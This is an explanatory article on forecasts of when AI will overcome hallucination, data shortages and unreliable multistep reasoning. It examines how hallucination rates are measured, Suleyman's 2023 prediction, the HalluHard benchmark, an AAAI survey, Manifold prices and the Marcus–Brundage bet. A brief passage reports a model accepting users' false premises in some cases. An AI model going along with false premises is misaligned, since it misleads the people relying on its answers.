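# Forecasts of when AI will overcome hallucination, limited data and unreliable multistep reasoning

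## The three limits and what a forecast about them must specify

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use those patterns to write new text, such as answers to questions, summaries and computer code. Companies sell them as chat assistants and, increasingly, as agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps. The models have improved fast, but three weaknesses have persisted through several generations. They make things up. They depend on a supply of human writing that may run short, and they can't access much of the information they would need while working. They also tend to fail at long tasks in which one early mistake makes the later steps wrong. Developers, researchers and forecasters have predicted when these weaknesses will end, and some of the predicted dates have passed.

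### The limits

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The model could have abstained, which means saying that it does not know, and Kalai and colleagues blame its guessing on training and tests that reward guesses. A web search would help with the birthday, but not every hallucination comes from a missing fact. When they asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The word has one D and was in the question, so a search would not have helped.

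"Data" covers two different shortages. The training-data limit is the shortage of new human-made material to train models on. A model learning to write well in a language with few printed books, for example, soon has little left to learn from. The data-access limit is a system's inability to reach information that exists but is private, restricted, paywalled or unrecorded. An assistant can't explain why a parcel is late if it can't log in to the warehouse records, or if the driver mentioned the reason only to a colleague on the phone. More efficient learning might ease the training-data shortage, but getting access to existing information requires permission, payment or someone to write it down. A forecast that "the data problem" will be over by some year can therefore be right about one shortage and badly wrong about the other.

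Multistep reasoning is work in which later steps depend on earlier ones being right. If an assistant planning a holiday gets the date of the flight wrong, the hotel and train tickets will be wrong too. If errors are independent and the system never goes back to fix one, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. *Current Limitations of LLMs*, a forum post of July 2026, points out that a second pass that catches nine in ten mistakes cuts a 10% error rate to about 1%, at twice the cost, but concedes that checking is sometimes much harder than that.

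### What a forecast has to name

A usable forecast specifies a system, a threshold, a date and a probability. Nobody could settle a bet on "Hallucination will be solved in a few years", because it specifies none of these.

The system could be the best model on sale or the free one that most people use, working with a search engine or from memory. The threshold is the measured level at which the limit counts as overcome, and it has to include the difficulty of the test. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares a high jumper who has cleared 85% of her attempts with one who can clear two metres. A spectator learns very little from the percentage without knowing the height of the bar. Similarly, an error rate of 2% is remarkable on questions about obscure case law but unimpressive on questions about capital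 cities.

Whether AI can handle long tasks depends heavily on the success rate required. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Current Limitations of LLMs* reads METR's charts as showing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has a horizon of about 17 hours at 50% success, about three hours at 80%, and four minutes at 99%. The 17-hour figure is the least certain, since METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. A forecast of "AI that can do a day's work" could therefore have come true already or be a long way off, depending on which success rate the forecaster had in mind.

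A forecast needs a specific date because "a few years" can keep being pushed back. It needs a probability because "will" can mean 60% to one speaker and 99% to another. Probabilities also let forecasters be scored fairly later, since events they called 70% likely should happen about seven times in ten over many forecasts. The rules for resolution, which is the judgment of whether a forecast came true, also need to be set beforehand, or both sides will claim they were right.

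Even a precise threshold can fail to capture what users care about. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system whose failures follow a pattern is easier to use than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably, since people can guard against a pattern. A lower average error rate doesn't by itself make failures more predictable.

### Counting hallucinations

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate can correctly be reported as 10% of all questions, 14% of the 70 it answered, or 25% of the 40 it failed to get right. The table compares this model with two other invented ones. One has the same knowledge but guesses on the 30 questions instead of declining, and gets three of them right. The other is a stronger model that also never declines.

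| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those answered | Wrong, of those not got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| Guesser | 63 | 37 | 0 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| Strong, never declines | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 100% |

A person reading an answer probably wants to know what share of answered questions the model gets wrong, but benchmarks often count wrong answers as a share of all questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) does this, as does *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which also reports the share of questions answered. By that measure, the hallucination rate is the answer rate minus the accuracy, here 70% minus 60%. If a model's accuracy can't rise any further, it can answer more questions only by getting more of them wrong.

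The method of counting that gives 25% comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave models 6,000 difficult questions without web search or other tools, and told them that declining was better than a wrong answer. Their hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered partly correctly or declined. It measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. The strong model in the table scores 100% with only five errors because it got every question fully correct or wrong.

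The hallucination rate can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In the results from November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate of 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right. It answered about 26% of the other 84% incorrectly, or 22 of every 100 questions, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% right, and their hallucination rates of 81% and 64% mean roughly 49 and 39 wrong answers per 100 questions. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Jackson and colleagues therefore report a second score, which subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right. The cautious model in the table scores 50 on that measure and the guesser scores 26, although the guesser has higher accuracy.

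A model's hallucination rate can depend heavily on how often it declines to answer. In *KGHaluBench*, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, were both 38.8% accurate, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. GPT-5-Mini declined about half of the questions, which lowers its hallucination rate but also makes it much less useful. A developer could meet almost any hallucination target by making a model decline more questions, so *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats the risk of error and the share of questions answered as figures to report together.

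An abstention can also contain false claims. For *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on things that don't exist, researchers read 64 abstentions and found that 23 went on to make specific factual claims about related matters. Of those 23, 11 contained a falsehood. A benchmark that counts every "I don't know" as harmless would miss them. Some tests don't score truth at all. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gives models 100 questions with no supporting text and records whether they abstain. Two forecasts of "a hallucination rate below 5%" can therefore be about quite different things.

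### The AI Security Institute's list

In *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, examined what kept the systems of September 2025 from being able to automate most cognitive labour. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the Institute, and held a workshop with its research unit.

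Experts disagree about whether larger versions of today's language models will be enough to produce such AI or whether a fundamentally different approach is needed. The team mostly interviewed people who think scaling will be enough, because it wanted to examine barriers in the fairly near future. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), AISI's public summary, warns that the result does not represent the full spectrum of opinion. This choice of interviewees probably tilts the list towards gaps that look closable, because someone who expects scaling to be enough has little reason to name a weakness that the present kind of model can never lose. Even so, a number of interviewees thought that such AI would be impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release.

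The study has eight indicators of progress, which the summary covers under six headings.

| Limit | Proposed signs of progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to verify | Wins in competitions that need human judges, such as certain essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer tasks on benchmarks like METR's, and the same trend outside software; signs in a model's written reasoning of deliberate efforts to stay on task |
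| Complex environments | Better results in field tests such as Project Vend, in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine and made no profit |
| Reliability | Scores on long serial problems (RE-Bench, HCAST) and on hallucination tests (HalluEval, HalluLens, HHEM) |
| Adaptability | Scores on tests of memory for context (LoCoMo, LongMemEval); models that adjust their own internal weights in real use |
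| Original insight | More AI-generated hypotheses that hold up; AI-written papers in leading journals |

Hallucination belongs under reliability. Multistep reasoning belongs under both reliability and long tasks, which AISI connects by noting that small errors in many sequential steps can compound into larger failures. Neither the shortage of training data nor the lack of access to data has its own heading. The first row comes closest to the training-data limit, since it describes developers lacking a clear signal of success to train on. Adaptability is loosely related to data access, because learning a job means taking in a lot of local context.

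Some signs on the list are more useful for forecasts than others. Winning an essay prize is close to a threshold, because a jury either awards the prize or doesn't. For reliability, AISI names the tests but doesn't specify in the summary what score would be good enough. The only dated projection, which extends METR's trend to month-long tasks at 50% reliability by 2030, concerns task length. Parts of the list are also out of date. In October 2025, AISI judged that people still had the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, but the figures for Claude Mythos already exceed that length, at least at 50% success.

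### Grounds for a forecast

Forecasters often base a date on what a developer has said. Developers see unreleased systems and know what their colleagues are trying next, but they also raise money on the strength of their predictions. Surveys and prediction markets pool many people's judgments, which averages out individual errors but not shared ones. Prunty and colleagues distrust expert forecasts of AI ability in general, because the systems are opaque and unlike people and the forecasts go out of date as models change. They would rather ask experts what their own work demands. Other forecasters extend a measured trend or reason from first principles about what a task should require. Forecasters often combine these methods. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, for example, proposes going through the areas where models still fall short of well-educated people, measuring the speed of progress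 in each, and then estimating how hard the remaining barrier is.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, contrasts forecasting by extrapolation with forecasting from first principles. He argues that extrapolators picture future AI as present AI that can do somewhat more. When Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 which jobs computers might take over, they assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Within a decade, programs that learn from examples had proved this wrong. Later in the 2010s, economists described AI as a machine for making predictions, shortly before it began to write and draw. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do includes neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil sees the same error in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that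 AI would add 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the roughly 20% of tasks exposed to current language models, keeps the 23% of those that would be worth automating, and applies a modest cost saving, so his estimate leaves out tasks that AI cannot yet do.

Where AI can't do a task at all, there is no useful trend to extend, so Erdil turns to the brain as proof that the task can be done with a finite amount of computation. By his estimate, a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or 10^24 over the first thirty years of life. Developers can now match both figures, and on most tasks they can match the data that a person takes in over a lifetime, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution cannot have used more than about 10^45 operations to find one, and AI developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. Erdil treats each factor of ten in between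 as equally likely to be the one at which developers find such an algorithm. If the total they have used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cross three of the 15 to 19 factors of ten, which he rounds to a 20% chance. He halves that to 10% because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

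That number depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood, which Erdil adopts because he has no better way to narrow the range. It concerns human-level AI as a whole and does not indicate when any single weakness will be overcome. His evidence on the two methods' track records is also lopsided, because he collects extrapolations that failed, while his best-known example of first-principles forecasting, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, cannot yet be judged.

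Despite the essay's title, Erdil thinks that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, and prefers first principles for tasks that it does very badly or not at all. By that test, it is reasonable to extrapolate trends in hallucination and multistep reasoning, since models already answer many hard questions and finish many long tasks. Forecasting the training-data limit largely means estimating how much text exists and how fast developers use it up. Neither method works well for data access. Whether a hospital opens its records, for example, depends on law and consent, which can't be predicted from benchmark trends or estimates of the brain's computing power.

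A sharp change in the speed of AI progress would make any of these dates unreliable. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months, and a slow one takes many years. One route that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes is a self-accelerating cycle in which AI systems automate AI research. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses "taken off" to mean only that progress has rapidly accelerated.

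## Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 forecast that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI start-up Inflection, posted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". He called this a big deal, with implications far more profound than the mistakes models were making at the time. *AI gets accurate*, Crovitz's essay looking ahead to 2024, records the replies. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, said that he had offered to bet Suleyman $25,000 and had heard nothing back, and invited Yudkowsky to double the stake. Marcus later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" so that a model could still get things wrong 20% of the time.

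Most people would probably take "largely eliminated" to mean that errors were much rarer than one answer in five. But Marcus is the only source for the 20% figure, and Suleyman may have wanted a safer threshold for a bet than for a post. Marcus thought 20% far too lax for news, biography or medical information, and wrote that if the big companies could do no better, they should be legally responsible for their errors. Crovitz describes only a proposed bet and gives no sign that the two men agreed on terms. Marcus later made a bet about AI with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher.

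Suleyman's reasons for the forecast are harder to find. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive who founded the search engine Neeva, asked him to elaborate and to point to relevant papers, but Crovitz records no answer. Ramaswamy himself thought that a model's output is only as good as its input, which includes the internet's many false claims.

Even with the 20% figure, the forecast is ambiguous. "By 2025" could mean the start or the end of the year. It is also unclear what the 20% is a share of. If 5% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one false claim. The model would then meet a 20% threshold for claims but miss it for five-claim answers.

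The forecast also gives no starting error rate, though "largely eliminated" implies a big fall. Crovitz gives one figure from 2023, from his own company NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. In its test, ChatGPT and Google's Bard spread between 80% and 98% of a sample of known falsehoods. But NewsGuard's staff were trying to make the chatbots fail, so the result is weak evidence of how they handled everyday questions. If models already got fewer than one in five everyday answers wrong in June 2023, they had met Suleyman's threshold before he posted.

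### Other dates from people in the industry

Suleyman's forecast wasn't unusually bold for 2023. Marcus says that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered that year to bet him any amount of money that hallucinations would go away in three months, then backed out when Marcus proposed $100,000. Marcus is the only source for this story, which appears in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025).

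Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a date in the same month as Suleyman. At a university in New Delhi, the computer scientist Ganesh Bagler told him that hallucinations might be acceptable in ChatGPT but were a serious problem in the recipes that Bagler's own systems invented. According to O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*, Altman replied that the problem would be in a "much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that people wouldn't still be talking about it by then. His deadline fell between December 2024 and June 2025. "Much better" is vague, but the evidence below mostly supports it. His prediction that people would stop talking about hallucinations failed, since OpenAI's own researchers published a paper in September 2025 on why models hallucinate. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a safer forecast in July 2023. He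 wrote that AI models could learn to tell fact from fiction "over time", which no result could contradict because he gave no deadline.

Raza Habib, whose London start-up Humanloop worked on more efficient ways to train language models, was the only one to give a technical reason. Royle (2024), in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, reports what he told a Fortune conference in London in April 2024. Developers train a model on a large body of text, fine-tune it, and then adjust it to match the answers that people prefer. Habib said that before this last step a model is surprisingly well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in an answer correlates well with whether the answer is true, but that the adjustment undoes this. He therefore thought the knowledge was "kind of there already", and developers only had to work out how to preserve it. When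 pressed on how long that would take, he said "Within a year."

Habib's argument is a decent reason to expect models to get better at signalling doubt, but not to expect them to stop hallucinating. A well-calibrated model still has to abstain when its confidence is low, and calibration can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Nothing in the argument supports a timeline of twelve months rather than five years either. Habib didn't think the problem had to be solved. He said that people already cope with search engines that return a list of links instead of an answer, and that a model meant to produce new ideas has to be able to propose things that are "weird and novel".

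Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has since claimed that language models no longer hallucinate, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

Some researchers in 2023 rejected the idea that hallucinations could be eliminated. "This isn't fixable," the linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien. In her account, a language model estimates which strings of words are likely, so it always makes things up and is correct only by chance. Developers might tune it to be right more often, she said, but it would still fail, probably in obscure cases where readers are less likely to notice. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, made the milder claim that models predict the next word and will do so inaccurately at some rate.

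Bender and Suleyman could both be right, although their claims sound opposed. A model that makes things up 10% of the time still has an unfixed problem, but it is well within Suleyman's 20%. Bender's "by chance" is the weakest part of her case, because a model whose confidence tracks the truth isn't right merely by luck. Her prediction about where the remaining errors would be has held up much better.

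### HalluHard

Much of the evidence for that comes from a test of models from late 2025. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions for *HalluHard*: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a court should admit a witness's testimony about a mechanic's travel plans. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model to cite a source for its factual claims.

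An automated judge then checks the answers. It extracts individual claims with their citations, searches the web in up to five rounds, and opens the sources in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cites a real paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, as evidence that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper says that the answers should not change over time.

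To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and drew five claims from each answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims per field for each model. In programming, they judged all 600 answers whole and failed any answer that contained an invented package or function. Two postgraduates also checked more than 120 claims from ten answers by hand. The judge agreed with them 97% of the time on whether a source existed and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported the claim, so some of these cases are hard for people too.

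The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. Developers have since replaced both models.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
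| GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

No model had an average below 30%. In individual fields, only GPT-5.2's programming score with search was below 20%. Search helped greatly with research and medical questions, but Claude did slightly worse with it in programming, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it in law.

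Search is much better at eliminating invented sources than invented content. On the research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% when it could search, while the share whose source did not support them fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. These results are close to what Bender predicted. A lawyer can spot an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't say what the model claims.

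Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in the fields with citations but fell in programming, apparently because the questions there became narrower.

Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions to see when models guess. The models tended to abstain when the artwork or research paper in the question was invented, but they hallucinated far more often about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure paper leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to make guessing worthwhile but not reliable. If so, Habib's calibration would help most with these questions, but a year was not enough time to preserve it.

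However, HalluHard measures whether a citation supports a claim, so the 30.2% can include true statements with the wrong citation. The figure also averages per-claim rates from three fields with a per-answer rate from the fourth.

### Why a hard test can't settle the forecast

Fan and colleagues made HalluHard difficult because existing tests had become too easy. GPT-5 in its thinking mode, which works through a problem before answering, gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right with web search, and about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1% even without search. HalluHard therefore concentrates on specialised questions. For instance, half of its research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

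A test like this measures how well a model does on hard questions, but not how often people ask them. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are hallucinations on easy questions and 30% are on questions like HalluHard's. If one question in ten is hard, the overall rate is about 4%. Hard questions would have to make up about two-thirds of all questions to push it above 20%. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that the error rates on some of its safety tests do not represent average traffic. It built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

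HalluHard does, however, refute Huang's claim if he meant it literally, since one confirmed hallucination is enough and Fan and colleagues found hundreds. Suleyman's forecast is about how often models hallucinate, so judging it requires a sample of what people actually ask.

### The forecast on ordinary use

The closest thing to such a sample comes from OpenAI, which tests its models on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. In the system card, or safety report, published with GPT-5.2 in late 2025, OpenAI put the share of responses with incorrect information at up to 5.8% with web browsing and up to 10.9% without. Both figures are well under 20%, even though they count whole responses, a stricter measure than counting individual claims.

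OpenAI chose the prompts and grading method behind these figures, and outsiders can't rerun the test because they don't have the conversations. Everyday use also includes requests such as polishing an email, which give a model little chance to state a false fact, so a sample of purely factual questions could give a higher rate.

Google's FACTS benchmark includes factual questions that models answer with a search tool. Results on these questions fall between OpenAI's figures and HalluHard's. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports accuracy of 83.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 77.7% for GPT-5 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The remaining responses may include abstentions as well as errors, so the FACTS and SimpleQA rows in the table below show maximum possible error rates.

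| Test | Model | What the rate counts | Rate | Under 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT-style prompts, with browsing | GPT-5.2 | Responses with incorrect information | Up to 5.8% | Yes |
| The same, without browsing | GPT-5.2 | Responses with incorrect information | Up to 10.9% | Yes |
| SimpleQA, with search | GPT-5 (thinking) | Questions not answered correctly | 4.9% | Yes |
| FACTS, with search | Gemini 3 Pro | Questions not answered correctly | 16.2% | Yes |
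| FACTS, with search | GPT-5 | Questions not answered correctly | 22.3% | Unclear |
| FACTS, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Questions not answered correctly | 26.8% | Unclear |
| HalluHard, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Unsupported claims, or faulty answers in programming | 30.2% | No |

By the definition Marcus reported, Suleyman's forecast probably came true for ordinary use of a leading model by the end of 2025. It is less certain that it had come true by the start of that year, since these models weren't out yet.

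The forecast failed by the plain meaning of Suleyman's words. By OpenAI's figures, about one response in 17 contained incorrect information when the model could browse the web, and one in nine did when it could not. Few people would say that errors this frequent had been largely eliminated. In specialised work with citations, where a lawyer or doctor would most want to rely on a model, the forecast failed even by the 20% definition. Newer models still have weak spots. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, pushed back on false premises in only 77.2% of cases.

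If Suleyman and Marcus had bet $25,000 on the 20% figure without naming a test, each could have cited a respectable study showing that he had won.

### What insiders know and what they gain

Developers' biggest advantage in judging such a forecast is their access to users' conversations. Only OpenAI can measure how often ChatGPT misleads its users on an ordinary day, and a developer that published such a measurement with its prediction would give outsiders something to check. Developers also see models at stages of training that the public never uses, which is the kind of knowledge Habib drew on. What they know about current models is therefore often worth hearing, but it is less clear that it helps them predict dates, since nobody knows how long an unsolved research problem will take. The label "insider" can also overstate someone's experience. Fortune's headline called Habib an "ex-Google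 AI researcher", but he had been a research intern there.

Crovitz thought developers had every incentive to fix hallucination, because they earn money by licensing their models to companies and governments that insist on trustworthy information. That is a fair reason to expect them to try, but it also gives them a reason to promise a fix before they have one, since a company is more likely to sign a contract in 2023 if it expects the flaw to be gone by 2025. Crovitz, who predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024, had his own interest, because NewsGuard licenses its ratings to Microsoft for use in a chatbot. Marcus is well known largely for his scepticism, so he has something to lose if hallucinations disappear.

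People with a commercial interest in AI don't all talk about hallucination in the same way. Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketing firms, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "actually an added bonus" for his customers because they suggested new angles. Amodei had a chatbot to sell but said that every model hallucinated. Altman told the audience in New Delhi that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

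A bet should in principle separate what forecasters believe from what they want customers to believe, but refusing one, as Marcus says Hoffman did, is weak evidence of insincerity. The head of an AI company has little use for another $25,000, and losing in public could cost far more.

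## The AAAI survey, the Manifold markets and the Marcus–Brundage bet

An executive's forecast reflects one person's knowledge and commercial interests. Surveys and prediction markets draw on many people, most of whom don't sell chatbots, and a bet makes a confident forecaster pay for being wrong. Forecasters have applied all three methods to hallucination. The survey gives no date, the market question is about whether the problem will be "fixed", and the bet is mostly about other abilities.

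### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed its community for *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025) and received 475 responses. About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly at universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Around 60% disagreed that "either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved".

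The report gives no year for "soon", so one respondent may have had two years in mind and another ten. It also omits the wording of the question and the number of people who answered it. That number was probably well below 475, because respondents chose their topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025). If the share for factuality was between the two, the 60% comes from about 170 to 260 people.

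If the 170 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, and the doubters would still be a majority. But they chose to answer, and *AI Perception vs. Reality* warns readers to keep this self-selection bias in mind when interpreting its results. Over 75% of those who answered on factuality said the subject was relevant to their own research. Specialists know the problem best, but they may also be inclined to think that much work remains because they have chosen to work on it.

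The 60% figure also covers two different problems, factuality and trustworthiness. AAAI defines a factual system as one that doesn't output false statements. A trustworthy system must also be robust, respect human values and be understandable to people. In the same survey, 59% agreed that trustworthiness as currently formulated is ill-defined, so it is hard to know what respondents who said it wouldn't soon be solved meant.

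Some of the other 40% may have been undecided rather than optimistic. On two statements in the report's chapter on evaluation, 17% and 25% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. If a similar share was undecided about factuality, only 15% to 23% expected a solution soon.

The chapter's opening summary overstates the survey's findings as "most scientists are pessimistic". The survey result also doesn't contradict Suleyman's forecast, at least on the lenient definition that Marcus reported. A researcher could expect models to get fewer than one answer in five wrong and still deny that factuality, meaning no false statements, would soon be solved.

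The survey is also dated. The report's panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and its evidence that factuality was "far from solved" came from SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. In December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered less than half of the questions correctly. GPT-5 has since answered nearly all of them correctly with web search, which makes the test easier, but some respondents might answer differently after seeing that result. Henry Kautz, the computer scientist who chaired the factuality chapter, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems and that perception lags "about a year or two behind the technology". He expected the next improvement to come from teams of AI agents that check each other's facts.

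Many respondents seem to have thought that current models' architecture was part of the problem. When asked how to improve factuality, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures as important, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools. Developers have since made much more progress with tools, especially search, than with new architectures.

Little evidence shows whether the panel has changed its mind. Smith's *AAAI presidential panel* (July 2026) announced a video discussion between Kautz, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington and Kush Varshney of IBM. Its listed topics include why preventing false outputs "remains AI's toughest problem". The recording may be older than the announcement, since Underline's *The Future of AI Research* (2025) lists a webinar on the same chapter under 17 November 2025.

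A more useful survey would name a test and a pass mark. It could then ask half the respondents for the probability that models will pass by a given year, and the other half for the year by which that probability reaches 50%. If the two halves gave very different answers, readers would know not to lean on either. AI researchers do seem to want better records of this kind. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 59% supported a public collection of predictions about AI, checked regularly for accuracy. (The 40% who agreed and the 29% who strongly agreed add up to 69%, so one of these numbers is wrong.)

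### The falling price on Manifold

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. The price of a bet on "yes" serves as the traders' collective estimate of its probability. Traders put the probability that hallucinations will be fixed by the end of 2028 at 58% in November 2024, 49% in April 2025, 45% in December 2025 and 40% in February 2026. They became less hopeful even though models improved a lot over those fifteen months.

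Part of the explanation is that time was running out. If traders in November 2024 thought that a fix, until it arrived, had the same chance of arriving each month, a 58% chance over about four years works out at 1.7% a month. As months pass without a fix, fewer chances remain before the deadline, so the price should fall even if nobody learns anything new about AI.

| Date | Actual price | Price if only time had passed |
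|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 58% | 58% |
| April 2025 | 49% | 54% |
| December 2025 | 45% | 47% |
| February 2026 | 40% | 45% |

On this assumption, passing time accounts for about 13 of the 18 points, which is probably an overestimate. If models improve gradually, a fix is more likely in 2028 than in 2025, so a year without one should not have surprised forecasters.

New evidence explains less of the price's fall than one might expect. The largest fall beyond what the calculation predicts came before April 2025, so the paper OpenAI researchers published that September on why models hallucinate can't have caused it. Between April and December, time alone would have taken the price from 49% to about 42%, but it fell only to 45%. New models released in that period, including GPT-5, may have encouraged traders slightly.

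Changing expectations about how "fixed" will be interpreted could explain the whole fall. A trader might think there is a 90% chance that models will meet a lenient standard by 2028, such as errors in fewer than one answer in twenty, and a 5% chance that they will meet a strict one, such as almost no errors at all. If the trader sees a 38% chance that the person settling the question will apply the strict standard, a fair price is 58%. If that chance rises to 59%, the fair price drops to 40%, even though the trader's view of AI hasn't changed.

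People's standards may have become stricter. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools may be hallucinating less but still give wrong answers in polished, confident language. Readers can miss a false but plausible citation or an error in a mostly correct summary. Someone who has just been misled by a subtle error is unlikely to call the problem fixed, even if such errors have become rare. The article appeared after the last of these market prices, so it can illustrate the mood but can't have affected them.

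Traders also have little reason to correct a price that is somewhat wrong. A trader who thinks that 40% should be 30% has to tie up play money until the question closes, and that money could earn a quicker return elsewhere. Movements of a few points may therefore mean nothing. Passing time and uncertainty about the word "fixed" are together enough to explain the fall, so the market is poor evidence that traders think the technology is getting worse.

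Forecasters can avoid uncertainty over how a question will be resolved by judging the outcome themselves. A researcher at Epoch AI listed parts of their job and forecast when AI would do each one well enough, on its first try, that they would use the result. One was replicating an interactive web page for a complex economic model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, produced a working page, but it was "full of factual inaccuracies" and had parts missing. The researcher gave a 10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. Unlike the AAAI survey, these forecasts have dates and probabilities, and the researcher knows exactly what would count as success. But nobody else can check the researcher's judgment, and success requires much more than getting the facts right.

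### What Marcus and Brundage bet on

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, published the terms of a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses if it can't. Marcus had earlier failed to get Suleyman to agree to a $25,000 bet.

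Let *p* be Brundage's probability that AI will manage eight tasks. He gains $2,000 for his charity with probability *p* and loses $20,000 with probability 1 − *p*, so he breaks even when 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 10/11, or about 91%. Judged purely as a gamble, the bet makes sense for him only if he is more confident than that.

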